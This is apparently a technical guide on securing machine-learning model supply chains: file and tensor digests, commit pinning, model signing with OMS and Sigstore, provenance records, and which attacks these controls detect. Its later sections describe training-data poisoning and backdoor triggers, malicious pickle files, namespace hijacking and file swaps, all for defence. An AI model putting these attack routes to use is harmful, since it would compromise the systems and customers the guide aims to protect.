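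Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the weights on the GPU that runs the model. At present, a CPU checks the file and then sends the weights to the GPU, and they warn that an attacker could tamper with the weights on the way. Their proposal is promising but incomplete. They say GPU hashing works on current hardware, but tamper-proof verification has to wait for Intel TDX Connect, a planned feature that sets up a protected channel between an isolated virtual machine and a GPU.

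None of these measures helps against an attacker who controls the whole server, since that attacker can remove the check.

### Work out why the digests differ

Most mismatches probably have an ordinary cause. A download may have stopped early, leaving the file shorter than it should be. Git on Windows may have changed the line endings in a configuration file. Often someone has updated the model's files and forgotten to publish new digests.

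| What somebody did | Do the weights change? | Which digests change |
|---|---|---|
| Converted pickle files to safetensors at the same precision | No | All the weight files |
| Quantized the weights to 4 bits | Yes | All the weight files, and usually the configuration |
| Saved the model in six shards instead of four | No | All the shards and the index |
| Edited the metadata in one shard's header | No | That shard only |

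A publisher may re-shard a model for reasons unrelated to the model itself. Red Hat reported in April 2025 that Hugging Face recommended files of around 20 GB and refused any above 50 GB, so a publisher with a larger file had to split it before uploading. Metadata is an easy cause to miss. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, shape and position of each tensor (an array of numbers, such as the weights of one layer). The header may also hold free-form notes, such as the name of the program that saved the file. Changing a single note changes the file's digest but leaves every tensor unchanged.

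Even if a mismatch has a plausible explanation, the team should find the person or pipeline job responsible, confirm the change and approve a new manifest before loading the model. If the team just assumes that a colleague re-sharded the weights, it could load shards that an attacker has replaced. It should never turn off the check to get the service running again.

Each derived version needs its own manifest and a recorded link to its parent. If the team makes a 4-bit version of the classifier, the link should contain the digest of the original's manifest, because a name such as `document-classifier` could refer to any release. The record should also give the conversion tool, its version and its settings, so that others can check the claimed relationship by repeating the conversion and comparing the results, as Liu and Tsai did with GGUF files.

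C2PA sets out a similar scheme in which each file lists its "ingredients", with a digest for each. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, and so does a LoRA adapter. C2PA also suggests treating a compressed file as an ingredient of the uncompressed one, and recording each checkpoint of a long training run as a descendant of the previous checkpoint. A team may describe a base model running with an adapter either as one fine-tuned model or as two models working together, but C2PA has not yet said how to record two models working together. For a security check, recording the digests of both the base model and the adapter is safer than recording only one, because a change to either file changes the output.

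Spoczynski and Melara observe that every round of fine-tuning, quantization or pruning (removing weights that contribute little) requires new digests. If the classifier's team offered five quantized versions of each release, it would have to approve six manifests each time, so the conversion job should write them automatically.

### Hash the tensors instead of the files

Three of the four changes in the table no longer cause a mismatch if the team hashes the model's contents instead of its files. A program hashes each tensor's name, shape, data type and values, sorts the results by tensor name, and hashes the sorted list. Re-sharding the model or adding a note to a header doesn't change the final digest. Neither does converting from pickle to safetensors, provided the new file keeps the tensor names and precision. Quantization still changes the digest, as it should, because it changes the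 weights.

Hashing the tensors rather than the whole file requires a program to open and interpret the file before verifying that it is genuine. Opening a pickle file can run an attacker's hidden code before the check begins. Tensor digests also leave out the tokenizer, the configuration and any custom code. Two programs that treat names or number types differently will get different digests for the same model, whereas any SHA-256 tool gives the same digest for the same file.

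Performance depends on how the program reads the tensors. *Sentry* compares three methods on the GPU. The first hashes the layers separately and combines the results in a tree. It was much slower for ResNet152, an image-recognition network with many layers, than for VGG19, which has more parameters but far fewer layers. The second copies all the layers into one continuous block and hashes that, but it needs extra memory equal to the size of the model, which would be another 14 GB for the classifier. The third hashes the layers in place in memory and did well on both speed and memory use. Both networks are much smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the timings.

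The classifier's team should therefore use file digests to decide whether to load the model, and tensor digests as a secondary check. If a shard fails the file digest check after someone reports re-sharding the model, and the files are in safetensors format, matching tensor digests can confirm that the weights are the same.

### What a model hub checks, and why to pin a commit

Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository. Git handles large files poorly, so Hugging Face keeps the weights in separate storage and records the SHA-256 digest and size of each weight file. A small file such as `config.json` usually sits in the repository itself, where Git identifies it by a SHA-1 hash.

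Users can compare their copies with these records using Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` command, which reports any files whose checksums don't match and exits with an error code that a script can act on. Two options, `--fail-on-missing-files` and `--fail-on-extra-files`, make the command fail when the local copy lacks files that are on the hub or has files that aren't. Hugging Face (2025) explained during the command's development that it lists the hub's files for a given revision, matches them to the local copies and compares the checksums one by one.

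Third-party tools offer something similar. For example, *hf-fetch-model 0.10.1* checks files against the SHA-256 digests that the hub keeps for large files. The hub keeps no such digests for small files, so a tool that uses only these digests can't check an ordinary configuration file.

Such commands are good at finding damaged downloads and files changed on the local disk. They don't help if the hub's copy is bad, since the hub records a digest for whatever someone uploads from the publisher's account. The classifier's team should run the command when it downloads the base model, then save its own manifest and check against that from then on.

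The local cache is another reason to check again later. Hugging Face's *Understand caching* describes how the download library keeps whole files, and pieces that several files share, so that it never fetches the same data twice. A program may therefore load a file months after the team downloaded it, and a check made on the day of the download won't detect any changes since then.

The team also has to tell the hub which version it wants. By default, the Transformers library asks for the repository's main branch. A branch is a label that moves to the newest commit each time the publisher uploads something, so the same line of code can fetch different weights in December than it did in November. A commit hash doesn't move, so the team can put that in the loading call instead:

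```python
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    "example-lab/base-model",
    revision="0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567",
)
```

If an attacker uploads a malicious version the next day, a program that follows the branch will download it, while this one will keep requesting the older commit. The publisher can also move a tag such as `v1.0` by deleting it and recreating it on another commit. *model-hf 0.74.0*, a third-party library, converts branch and tag names into fixed revisions, which a team can record. If the model uses custom code from another repository, that code needs its own pin, which Transformers accepts as `code_revision`.

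A team that pins a commit no longer receives the publisher's corrections automatically, so someone has to look for new versions and approve them. The publisher may also delete the repository, and the pinned commit with it, which is one reason to keep a copy in the internal registry. If the commit was already malicious when the team chose it, the pin will keep it in place.

The team needs a digest as well as a pin, because the pin only specifies which version to request, and the team relies on the hub to send it. The 40-character commit hash in the example is a SHA-1 value, and SHA-1 is weak against a publisher who prepares two versions with the same hash in advance. The team should therefore record the commit to show where the files came from, and use its SHA-256 manifest to decide whether to load them.

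## Sign the digests and record where the model came from

An intruder who can replace the classifier's weights can often replace the digest published beside them too. A digital signature on the digest lets customers detect the replacement, because only the holder of the signer's private key can make a valid signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer gives out. Customers also have less to look up, since the name of the expected signer can stay the same for years while the digest changes with every release.

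### Inside the signature file

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing a whole model at once. Its reference tool is a Python package called `model-signing`, which works in five steps:

1. It hashes every file in the model's directory and lists the paths and digests.
2. It puts the list in an in-toto statement, a standard structure for claims about files.
3. It signs the statement and places both in an envelope, so the list and its signature travel together.
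4. It wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds the material needed to check the signature, such as a certificate.
5. It saves the bundle as a separate file, called `model.sig` by default.

The signature covers only the short list of digests, so signing takes little longer than hashing. Signing doesn't change the model's files. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, explains in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that putting the signature inside the model would mean adapting a growing number of file formats.

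To verify a model, the tool first checks the signature on the statement. It then rehashes the files on disk and compares the results with the signed list. The second step matters as much as the first, because a valid signature on the list doesn't show that the files match it.

### Sign the classifier and check it

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents the commands for the release of October 2025. By default, the tool signs with Sigstore, a free signing service that ties signatures to login accounts:

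```bash
pip install model-signing==1.1.1
model_signing sign classifier-1.5.0 --signature classifier-1.5.0.sig
```

The second command opens a login page, and the signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. The customer then runs:

```bash
model_signing verify classifier-1.5.0 \
  --signature classifier-1.5.0.sig \
  --identity "release@example.com" \
  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
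```

`PROVIDER` holds the address of the login service, which is `https://accounts.google.com` for a Google account. If an automated pipeline signs the model, the identity is the pipeline's own. For GitHub Actions, it consists of the repository, workflow file and branch, so a customer can require that the model came from the team's release workflow.

The identity is the most important part of the command. The bundle includes its own certificate, so an intruder could sign a backdoored classifier with a personal account and the signature would be valid. The customer can detect the swap only by checking the signer against the expected identity. The tool has no default for this identity, and the customer should take it from a contract or the supplier's documentation, not from the page that serves the download. Signing protects only customers who run the check and know which identity to expect,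 so the Coalition for Secure AI overstates its benefit when it claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model.

The `--ignore_unsigned_files` option weakens the check because it lets the tool accept files that are missing from the signed list, including an added `model.safetensors` that the service would load instead of the four shards. The tool also skips Git's own files by default, which is harmless as long as the service never reads them.

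A team should test that a failed check stops the service. The simplest way is to change one file and see whether the service still starts. According to the tool's release notes, version 1.0 had a bug in which the command-line script could report success and exit with a success code after verification had failed. A pipeline that relied on the exit code would have loaded the altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

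### Choose a key, a certificate or an account

The tool supports three main ways of signing, all with the same signature format. They differ in what the customer has to trust and in what happens after a theft.

| | Managed key pair | Organisation's certificates | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer must trust | That the public key really belongs to the team | The certificate authority, and the customer's copy of its root certificate | The login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and its log |
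| A thief can | Sign until every customer drops the key | Sign until customers reject the certificate | Sign as the team until it recovers the account |
| Works offline | Yes | Yes | Checking can; signing can't |
| Private models | Nothing becomes public | Nothing becomes public | The public log shows who signed and when |

**A managed key pair.** The team creates a key pair, keeps the private key and sends customers the public one:

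```bash
openssl genpkey -algorithm EC -pkeyopt ec_paramgen_curve:P-256 -out team-private.pem
openssl pkey -in team-private.pem -pubout -out team-public.pem
model_signing sign key classifier-1.5.0 --private_key team-private.pem --signature classifier-1.5.0.sig
model_signing verify key classifier-1.5.0 --signature classifier-1.5.0.sig --public_key team-public.pem
```

This is the simplest arrangement and suits a team with a few known customers. It becomes harder with more customers, because each needs the right public key and has to hear about every change. In the mailing-list discussion *Best practices for signature verifcation*, Josefsson (2026) argues that PGP, the oldest widely used signing system, has always struggled to distribute public keys, and that its newer competitors seem to have given up on the problem.

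Figures from software registries support his concern. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that only 72.9% of the signatures made in 2023 on Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, were valid. On PyPI, which stopped supporting PGP signatures that May, the share was 48.4%. Problems with public keys, such as expired or missing keys, caused more than 99% of the failures on both registries. Some developers signed with keys that had already expired. Customers who see that many false alarms will probably learn to ignore them.

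If someone steals the private key, the team has to warn every customer, issue a new key and sign its models again. A hardware signing device reduces this risk because the private key need not leave it. The tool can use one through PKCS #11, a standard interface for such devices. An intruder on the signing server could still use the device to sign files, but only until the team shut them out.

**An organisation's certificates.** A certificate authority, which may be the company's own, certifies that a signing key belongs to the team. Customers install the authority's root certificate once and can then accept any signing key it certifies, so the team can replace its keys without contacting them:

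```bash
model_signing verify certificate classifier-1.5.0 \
  --signature classifier-1.5.0.sig \
  --certificate_chain company-root.pem
```

After a theft, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this command doesn't accept a list of revoked certificates. A customer who runs only this command may keep accepting the thief's signatures, so the team needs another way to tell customers which certificate to reject.

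With Sigstore, the signer has no long-lived key to protect. As Sigstore describes it, the signer logs in, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a new key to the login identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public append-only log. The bundle contains proof of the log entry, which shows that the team signed while the certificate was valid, so customers can still verify the model years after the certificate expires.

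A thief has to steal the team's account instead of a key. While the thief controls the account, the thief's signatures pass verification just as the team's do, but each one leaves an entry in a public log under the team's name. The entries help only if someone monitors the log, so Sigstore advises signers to check it for their own identity and is developing a tool that does so. The false signatures remain valid after the team recovers the account, because the identity and the log entries are genuine. The team would have to publish the digests of the false models so that customers could block them.

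Google recommends Sigstore as the default because ordinary developers don't want to manage keys or replace them after a theft. Its claim that Sigstore's log guarantees every user gets exactly the same model is too strong, since an account holder can sign two versions and send them to different customers. Both signatures would appear in the log, where an observer could notice them, but the second customer could still load the second version.

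The public log is a drawback for private models. It doesn't contain the weights, but a certificate may reveal an employee's email address or the name of an internal repository, and the entries show how often the team releases. A company can instead run its own Sigstore service and point the tool to it with `--trust_config`. Independent monitors and witnesses check the public log, which is why Josefsson doesn't consider its centralisation a major problem, but a private log has only the observers that the company arranges.

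Company certificates with the key in a hardware device are the best choice for the document classifier, because the team sells it to organisations that may run it on isolated networks. Sigstore is better for a developer who publishes models for anyone to download, since strangers have no convenient way to get a company's root certificate.

Whichever method the team picks, it should sign the model as soon as training ends. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that an insider could alter the model between training and publication, and a signature made at publication would then cover the altered files. A second signature at publication is still useful as a record that the team meant to release this version.

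### Give the SBOM its own signature

The classifier's SBOM lists the digests of its four shards, and the model's signature covers the same digests. A customer who compares the two can tell that the SBOM describes this model. But the model's signature doesn't cover the rest of the SBOM. Someone could delete a vulnerable package's entry or the base model's name from the SBOM, and the model would still pass verification.

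The SBOM therefore needs its own signature, which the 2026 Minimum Elements also ask for. The team can embed the signature in the CycloneDX file, as the AIBoMGen platform does, or keep it in a separate file. Sigstore's general-purpose tool, Cosign, does the latter:

```bash
cosign sign-blob bom.json --bundle bom.sigstore.json
```

If the SBOM is in the model's directory and everything is signed together, correcting a wrong licence in the SBOM changes a signed file and invalidates the model's signature, although the weights are the same. For this reason, ralphbean argues for keeping the signatures separate in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the signing project's GitHub page. Security scans, test results and VEX statements may arrive months after the release, and adding any of them to the signed directory would also invalidate the original signature.

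Separate signatures make it easier to delete an inconvenient document without leaving a trace. ralphbean recommends that customers write a policy listing the documents they require and who must have signed each one. A missing SBOM then counts as a failure, just like a missing shard. This is the better arrangement, but it moves work to the customer, and a customer without such a policy won't notice the deletion.

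An in-toto statement can explicitly link the model to its SBOM. Its subject is the model's root hash, a single digest computed from the whole list of files, and its claim is the SBOM. An attacker can't attach a genuine SBOM from an older, cleaner version of the classifier to the current one, because the root hash wouldn't match. A plain signature on `bom.json` gives the same protection only if the customer compares the shard digests.

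A companion proposal by ralphbean, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, suggests storing all signed statements about a model in one file, `model.sigstore.jsonl`, with one bundle per line. A customer's security team could add a line recording that it had checked the model, and its quality team could add test results later. The production server would then look for both before loading the model. The proposal isn't yet settled convention, so suppliers and customers should agree on file names in advance.

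For the classifier, a customer would check the model's signature, then the SBOM's, and then whether the two contain the same shard digests. The customer should expect both signatures to come from the same company, unless the supplier has explained why the signers differ.

### Record how the model was made

A signature on the finished files doesn't show how they were made. The Coalition for Secure AI separates three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's digest, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives some other fact about it, such as a test score. A named party makes each claim, and customers decide whether to believe that party.

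Two frameworks from ordinary software security, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), provide formats for provenance. With in-toto, each step of a process produces a signed record containing the digests of its input and output files, so the customer can check that the expected parties carried out the steps in the expected order. SLSA defines levels of protection for builds and a record of how a build system produced a file. Google (2023) proposed extending such records to machine learning because they help users detect more advanced threats than signatures alone do. Sigstore's project has a separate tool that generates SLSA provenance for models trained through GitHub Actions or Google Cloud.

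A provenance record for the classifier would list its root hash as the output. The inputs would be the digest of the base model's manifest, the digest of the labelled documents and the commit of the training code. If the base model's developer had published a signed record too, the team's record could refer to it, and customers could follow the chain further back. Without one, the chain would start with the files the team downloaded.

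*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of records that runs from the training data to each answer a model gives. The record for quantization would contain digests of the original weights, the quantized weights and the conversion tool, along with the rounding error in each layer. An unusually large error could reveal tampering, but an attacker who kept the error within the normal range would pass this check. The draft expired in October 2026 and is one author's proposal, not a standard.

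A provenance record is only as trustworthy as the party that made it. If the classifier's team writes and signs its own record, the team can name a dataset it never used, and the signature will still be valid. Researchers have tried to solve this by having something other than the team observe the training.

The platform that trains a model can also act as the observer, as the research platform AIBoMGen does by producing an AIBOM during training. *AIBoMGen* reports that creating the signed records took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds in training runs that lasted from 13 seconds to nearly four minutes. That is about 3% of the shortest run and 0.2% of the longest. The time barely changed because the files to hash were the same size in each run. Hashing the classifier's 14 GB of weights would take far longer than the rest of the process, but would still be brief compared with fine-tuning.

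The greater drawback is limited flexibility. To stop users from falsifying the record, the platform lets them upload data, models and settings but not their own code. It supports only classification and regression with the TensorFlow library, on tables and images, so the classifier's team couldn't use it to fine-tune a language model. The prototype also signs every record with a single key, and anyone who stole that key could forge records for every model. The researchers suggest separate keys for each organisation, stored in hardware.

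A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator can't alter what runs inside. The processor can sign a statement identifying the code it is running, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can then rely on the chip maker, instead of the team or the cloud provider, to confirm what code is running.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) runs the training pipeline in such an environment, Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine. At each stage, it hashes the inputs and outputs, records what the pipeline did and signs the result with a key generated inside the environment. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or replace a stage without breaking the chain. It stores the records in a modified version of Rekor.

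They tried the system on two fine-tuning jobs, one with the language model BERT and one with a model that ranks search results. Training took up to 8% longer, which would add up to 48 minutes to a 10-hour job. They describe these tests as preliminary. Incomplete support for graphics processors is a more serious limitation for the classifier, because fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model happens mostly on them. The strongest guarantees would then cover the processor that coordinates the work but not the ones that change the weights.

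*Laminator* (2024) describes a system that uses Intel SGX to isolate a single program. The program trains a model and signs a record linking the digests of the model, its architecture, the training data and the settings. It can also test the model and sign the score. The classifier's team could use this to prove that a specific model reached a given accuracy on a test set with a known digest, which is much better evidence than a number typed into a model card.

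Recording the training added at most 0.32% to the training time, and almost nothing for larger jobs. This figure compares training in the isolated environment with and without the records, so it excludes the time added by the environment itself. The largest text model had about 2 million parameters and took 59 hours to train on an ordinary processor. The classifier has 3,500 times as many parameters, so its team would need graphics processors with their own isolation, such as NVIDIA's H100. *Laminator* leaves the use of these processors to future work.

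Signing individual answers costs relatively more. It added between 39% and 3,955% to the time of a single prediction, because the hardware needs almost 30 milliseconds for a signature and the smallest model answers in less than one. The researchers suggest asking the hardware to vouch for an ordinary signing key once, and using that key for each answer. By their timings, this brings the extra cost down to between 17% and 117%. (The paper's table lists the same results as 0.17 and 1.17 percent, but those numbers are ratios.)

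Hardware records still depend on several assumptions. Atlas does not cover attacks on the physical machine or attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. *Laminator* acknowledges that a leaked hardware key would let an attacker forge records, and researchers have extracted such keys from SGX. Atlas also assumes that its log operators and the people who check the records are honest.

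Cryptography can in principle prove that a training run took place without requiring anyone to trust the hardware, but such proofs are far too slow for now. *Laminator* cites a method that needed 72 seconds for one pass over 262,144 records with logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use.

None of these systems is ready for the classifier. For now, the team's best option is to have its pipeline sign an in-toto or SLSA record as soon as training ends, under an identity that individual engineers can't use. This gives customers weaker evidence than independent proof would, but it prevents an engineer from quietly rewriting the record later and commits the company to a specific account of how it made the model.

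### Who signs models, and who checks

Almost nobody signed models before 2025. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* counted 2.02 million commits to Hugging Face in 2023, of which 1,240 were signed and only 296 had a valid signature. The hub offered signing of Git commits, an older method than OMS. On Maven Central, which requires signatures, developers signed 97.1% of files that year. On Docker Hub, which has dedicated signing tools but doesn't require signatures, they signed only 1.0%, though all of those signatures were valid. Good tools seem to help developers sign correctly, but far more of them sign when the registry requires it. Neither the SolarWinds attack of 2020 nor the executive order that followed had any discernible effect on the registries' signing rates.

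*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the model-signing tool in April 2025. A few large companies have adopted it since then.

| Publisher or hub | What it signs | Since |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NGC catalogue | Every model that NVIDIA publishes there | March 2025 |
| IBM | Granite models | October 2025, with Granite 4.0 |
| Kaggle | Models on upload, in a prototype | No date for a full launch |
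| Hugging Face | No signing by the hub as of December 2025 | – |

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes NGC as the first major hub to sign its models. NVIDIA signs them with its own certificate, and signed models carry a badge. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has the badge. The signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but customers have to rely on NVIDIA for the link back to Meta.

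NVIDIA's instructions tell customers to download the model, the signature and the certificate, all from NGC. An intruder who controlled the whole catalogue could replace all three, just as they could replace a digest stored beside the download. Customers should get the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA through another channel and keep their own copy. They may also need to add the word `certificate` after `verify` in the published command, because without it version 1.1.1 would assume that the model has a Sigstore signature.

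IBM released Granite 4.0 in October 2025 and called its models the first to be both cryptographically signed and certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). However, IBM's *Signature verification* describes signing as an experimental feature that may change in incompatible ways. It has already changed at least once, since IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives the identity `granite.preview@ibm.com` for Granite 4.2 and earlier and has separate instructions for later models. A customer who upgrades to a newer Granite model may therefore have to update its verification script.

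OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle that signs models automatically when authors upload them. Authors don't have to do anything extra, which should help adoption, but a signature made at upload can't reveal a change made between training and upload. Hugging Face had no comparable feature when ralphbean wrote his proposal, although the signing project planned to work with the company on one. Publishers can still upload a `model.sig` file to Hugging Face themselves as an ordinary file.

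Signature checking has spread more slowly than signing. NVIDIA's software for running models, NIM, automatically compares only checksums. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate step that customers perform themselves. IBM likewise publishes commands for its users to run. A customer who loads a signed model from either company without this check gets no benefit from the signature.

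Organisations can require the check on their own servers. Sigstore has introduced a validation tool for models on Kubernetes, a system for running containers. The classifier's customers could also add the `verify` command to the start-up script that already compares digests, so that the service won't start unless the expected company signed the files.

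## Judge which attacks these controls detect

A server that checks digests and signatures at start-up will refuse any model file that differs from the one the classifier's team approved. The check detects changes made after approval, but not anything harmful that was already in the file. If somebody later reports a problem with a component, an SBOM helps customers find out whether they have it. Whether these controls reveal an attack therefore depends mostly on when it happens between training and use.

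### Data poisoned before the first digest

In a poisoning attack, someone plants examples in the training data to teach the model a behaviour its developer doesn't want. If the model behaves this way only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase, it has a backdoor. The team computes the classifier's digests after training, when the weights already contain the unwanted behaviour, so neither the digests nor the signature will reveal it.

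Hashing the data earlier helps a little. If the team hashes the labelled documents as soon as the labellers finish and compares the digest again just before training, it will detect any documents added or altered in between. The check won't reveal labels that a labeller deliberately got wrong, and it doesn't cover data that another company used to train the base model.

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory lost confidence in documentation as a defence. The group designed a detailed AIBOM and tried it on the laboratory's own language-model platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many entries depended on publishers' statements that the group could not verify, and a complete list of parts didn't show how they could combine into a vulnerability. The group then began scanning models directly.

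One of its scans looks for contaminated training data. A language model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on, so the scan compares these probabilities. The group tested it with 30 items on a 4-bit version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the scan scored 0.646 on contaminated inputs and 0.512 in a control run. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 50% of the contaminated items. However, its detection rate in the control run, where there was nothing to find, was 26.7% instead of about 5%, which makes the 50% hard to interpret. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such scans to decide what to investigate, not whether to accept a model.

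The classifier's team can also test the model with new documents, but a random sample is unlikely to expose a backdoor. If the trigger phrase appears in one document in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Even if it does, the single wrong label would be easy to overlook among the roughly 300 ordinary mistakes that a classifier with 97% accuracy makes on that set.

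Testers have a better chance if they start from what an attacker would want. An attacker of this service might want a fraudulent invoice filed as routine correspondence, so the testers should write many such invoices and check how the service files them. The team should also restrict who can edit the labelled documents and have a second person relabel a sample. These precautions make poisoning harder for an insider, though a careful one could still hide a few bad labels among thousands of good ones.

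### Files that run code when a program opens them

Python's pickle format stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can call other functions, including ones that run system commands, so a program that opens a malicious pickle file may run the attacker's code before it can inspect the contents. Files ending in `.pt` or `.joblib` often contain pickle data too. If the harmful code was already in the file when the team hashed it, the digest will match and hash verification won't detect the code. An AIBOM that lists the file's name at least shows the reader that the format may be unsafe.

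The safetensors format avoids this danger. The team can enforce its use with a loader policy, which limits the formats the service may open. Nathanson and colleagues tested such a policy together with a digest check. The loader accepted an intact safetensors shard, blocked a `.pt` file because of its format, and blocked a shard with one altered byte because its SHA-256 digest no longer matched.

This was more a demonstration than a test because it used only one file of each kind, but it shows why a team needs both checks. The format rule alone would have accepted the altered shard, and the digest check alone would have let the `.pt` file through if the publisher had included it in the manifest.

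Safe formats prevent only one kind of harm. A backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, so safetensors stores it like any other weights. A repository can also include Python code or compiled libraries beside the weights. Nathanson and colleagues list other attack routes, such as instructions hidden in the metadata of a GGUF file. Their policy treats ONNX, another model format, as safe, but they warn that attackers can add custom operations to ONNX files. A rule based only on file type would miss these operations, so they recommend a separate scan that allows only approved ones.

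Some older models exist only as pickle files. A scanner can read the instructions in a pickle file without running them and flag suspicious ones. Public hubs run such scanners, and their warnings are worth heeding, but a scanner that looks for known dangerous calls can miss attacks that use other calls. It can also flag a harmless file, because legitimate models need some function calls too. A safer approach is to convert the file to safetensors on an isolated machine with no network access, passwords or keys, then approve and hash the converted copy. Conversion removes the code but keeps any backdoor in the weights.

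### Publisher names that change hands

A model's name on Hugging Face combines the publisher's account name with a model name, as in `example-lab/base-model`. If the publisher deletes its account, someone else can register that account name and upload a different model under the old path. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms that offer models from Hugging Face. On each, they found models whose publishers no longer existed. They registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access, and deployed it through the platform. Both times, they got into the environment running the model.

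They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim. In some cases, the publisher had deleted its account, so the projects' downloads were already failing and users had a reason to investigate. In others, the publisher had transferred its models to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirect breaks and users receive the attacker's model without any interruption.

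The digest on the hub's page wouldn't help these users, because it would match the attacker's file. A digest the classifier's team had saved from an earlier download would reveal the swap immediately. A signature check would also reveal it, if the original publisher had signed the model and the team knew which signer to expect. A team downloading the model for the first time, from a publisher that never signed anything, would have no warning.

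Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning a commit, which protects existing users. Git derives the commit hash from the repository's contents and history, so an attacker can remove the files but can't replace them under the same hash unless they prepared a SHA-1 collision in advance. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a copy in trusted storage and searching code for model names, including in default settings and comments.

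Customers who choose a model from a cloud provider's list depend on the provider to do this. Vertex AI showed a green check mark beside some of the abandoned models, but the mark meant only that Google had confirmed the platform could deploy them. After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers had disappeared and blocking their deployment. With a daily scan, a model could still be deployed for some hours after its publisher's account is deleted.

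Lookalike names are harder to detect because the user has never had the right model. If an engineer mistypes `example-lab` and downloads a model from `exampel-lab`, the files match the hub's digests, and the lookalike publisher may even have signed them. The AIBOM will record the misspelled name, which a reviewer might notice. The team can reduce the risk by letting servers load models only from its internal registry and requiring a second person to check the publisher of each new model. If that person misses the mistake, the team will approve the lookalike model and add the model's digest to its own manifest.

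### Files swapped after approval

Digests work best against changes in storage or transit. If an intruder replaces a shard, a mirror serves a different file, or the hub returns a newer version under the same name, the new file won't match the saved digest. A file can then be changed undetected only in the short gap between checking it and loading it. Signatures also detect the replaced shard and the mirror's different file, but they may miss the newer version, since a publisher who signs every release will have signed that one too.

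*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes an attack that hash verification would have caught or missed depending on when the first digest was computed. Google's Python library for Vertex AI put uploaded models in a cloud storage folder with a predictable name and didn't check who owned the folder. An attacker who claimed the name in advance would receive the customer's model and could replace it before the platform read it. The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to do so, and Hadad's automated replacement took about 0.8 seconds. When the platform loaded the substitute, it ran Hadad's code. Google completed its fixes in version 1.148.0 of the library, released in April 2026.

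The customer could have detected the swap by computing a digest before uploading the model and checking the file against it at load. A digest computed after the upload, from the file in the platform's registry, would have matched the substitute, so the check would have missed the swap. The customer also needs control of the program that loads the model, because otherwise there may be nowhere to add the check. The safetensors format would have prevented the attacker's code from running, but the attacker could still have substituted different weights.

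An SBOM made from the finished container image wouldn't have listed the vulnerable library, because the library runs on the engineer's computer or in the release pipeline. Customers could have searched for the two versions that Hadad confirmed as vulnerable, 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, only if the team had also inventoried its build tools, for example in the `formulation` section of a CycloneDX file.

### A vulnerable package and two malicious releases

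The packages used with a model need the same attention as its weights. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets a program call models from many providers, had three security problems in 2026. SBOMs, digests and signatures can detect different things in each case.

The first was an ordinary vulnerability. Cohen and Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reported that an attacker could get past the authentication on one of LiteLLM's interfaces with an arbitrary access token. A second flaw let a logged-in user run code with full control of the server. The files matched the project's release, so checking digests and signatures did not reveal the flaws. As soon as the advisory appeared, a customer could have used SBOMs that listed LiteLLM and its version to find affected products, but would have missed products whose SBOMs left LiteLLM out.

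Cohen and Shriki also scanned about 3,000 internet-facing LiteLLM servers. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. A component inventory would look the same for those servers as for properly secured ones, so customers need to check the configuration separately.

SBOMs can also show that software doesn't include a compromised package. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including `mistralai`. LiteLLM told its users that they were unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and doesn't install that package. A customer with a complete SBOM could have confirmed this without waiting for the announcement.

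The other two problems were malicious releases of LiteLLM itself. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the March release to a publishing token exposed through an exploited dependency on Trivy, a scanner that many teams use to generate SBOMs. The attackers used the token to upload versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords, keys and files during installation. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes and quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. By then, users had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. One automated system can download a package repeatedly, so the number of victims was probably much lower.

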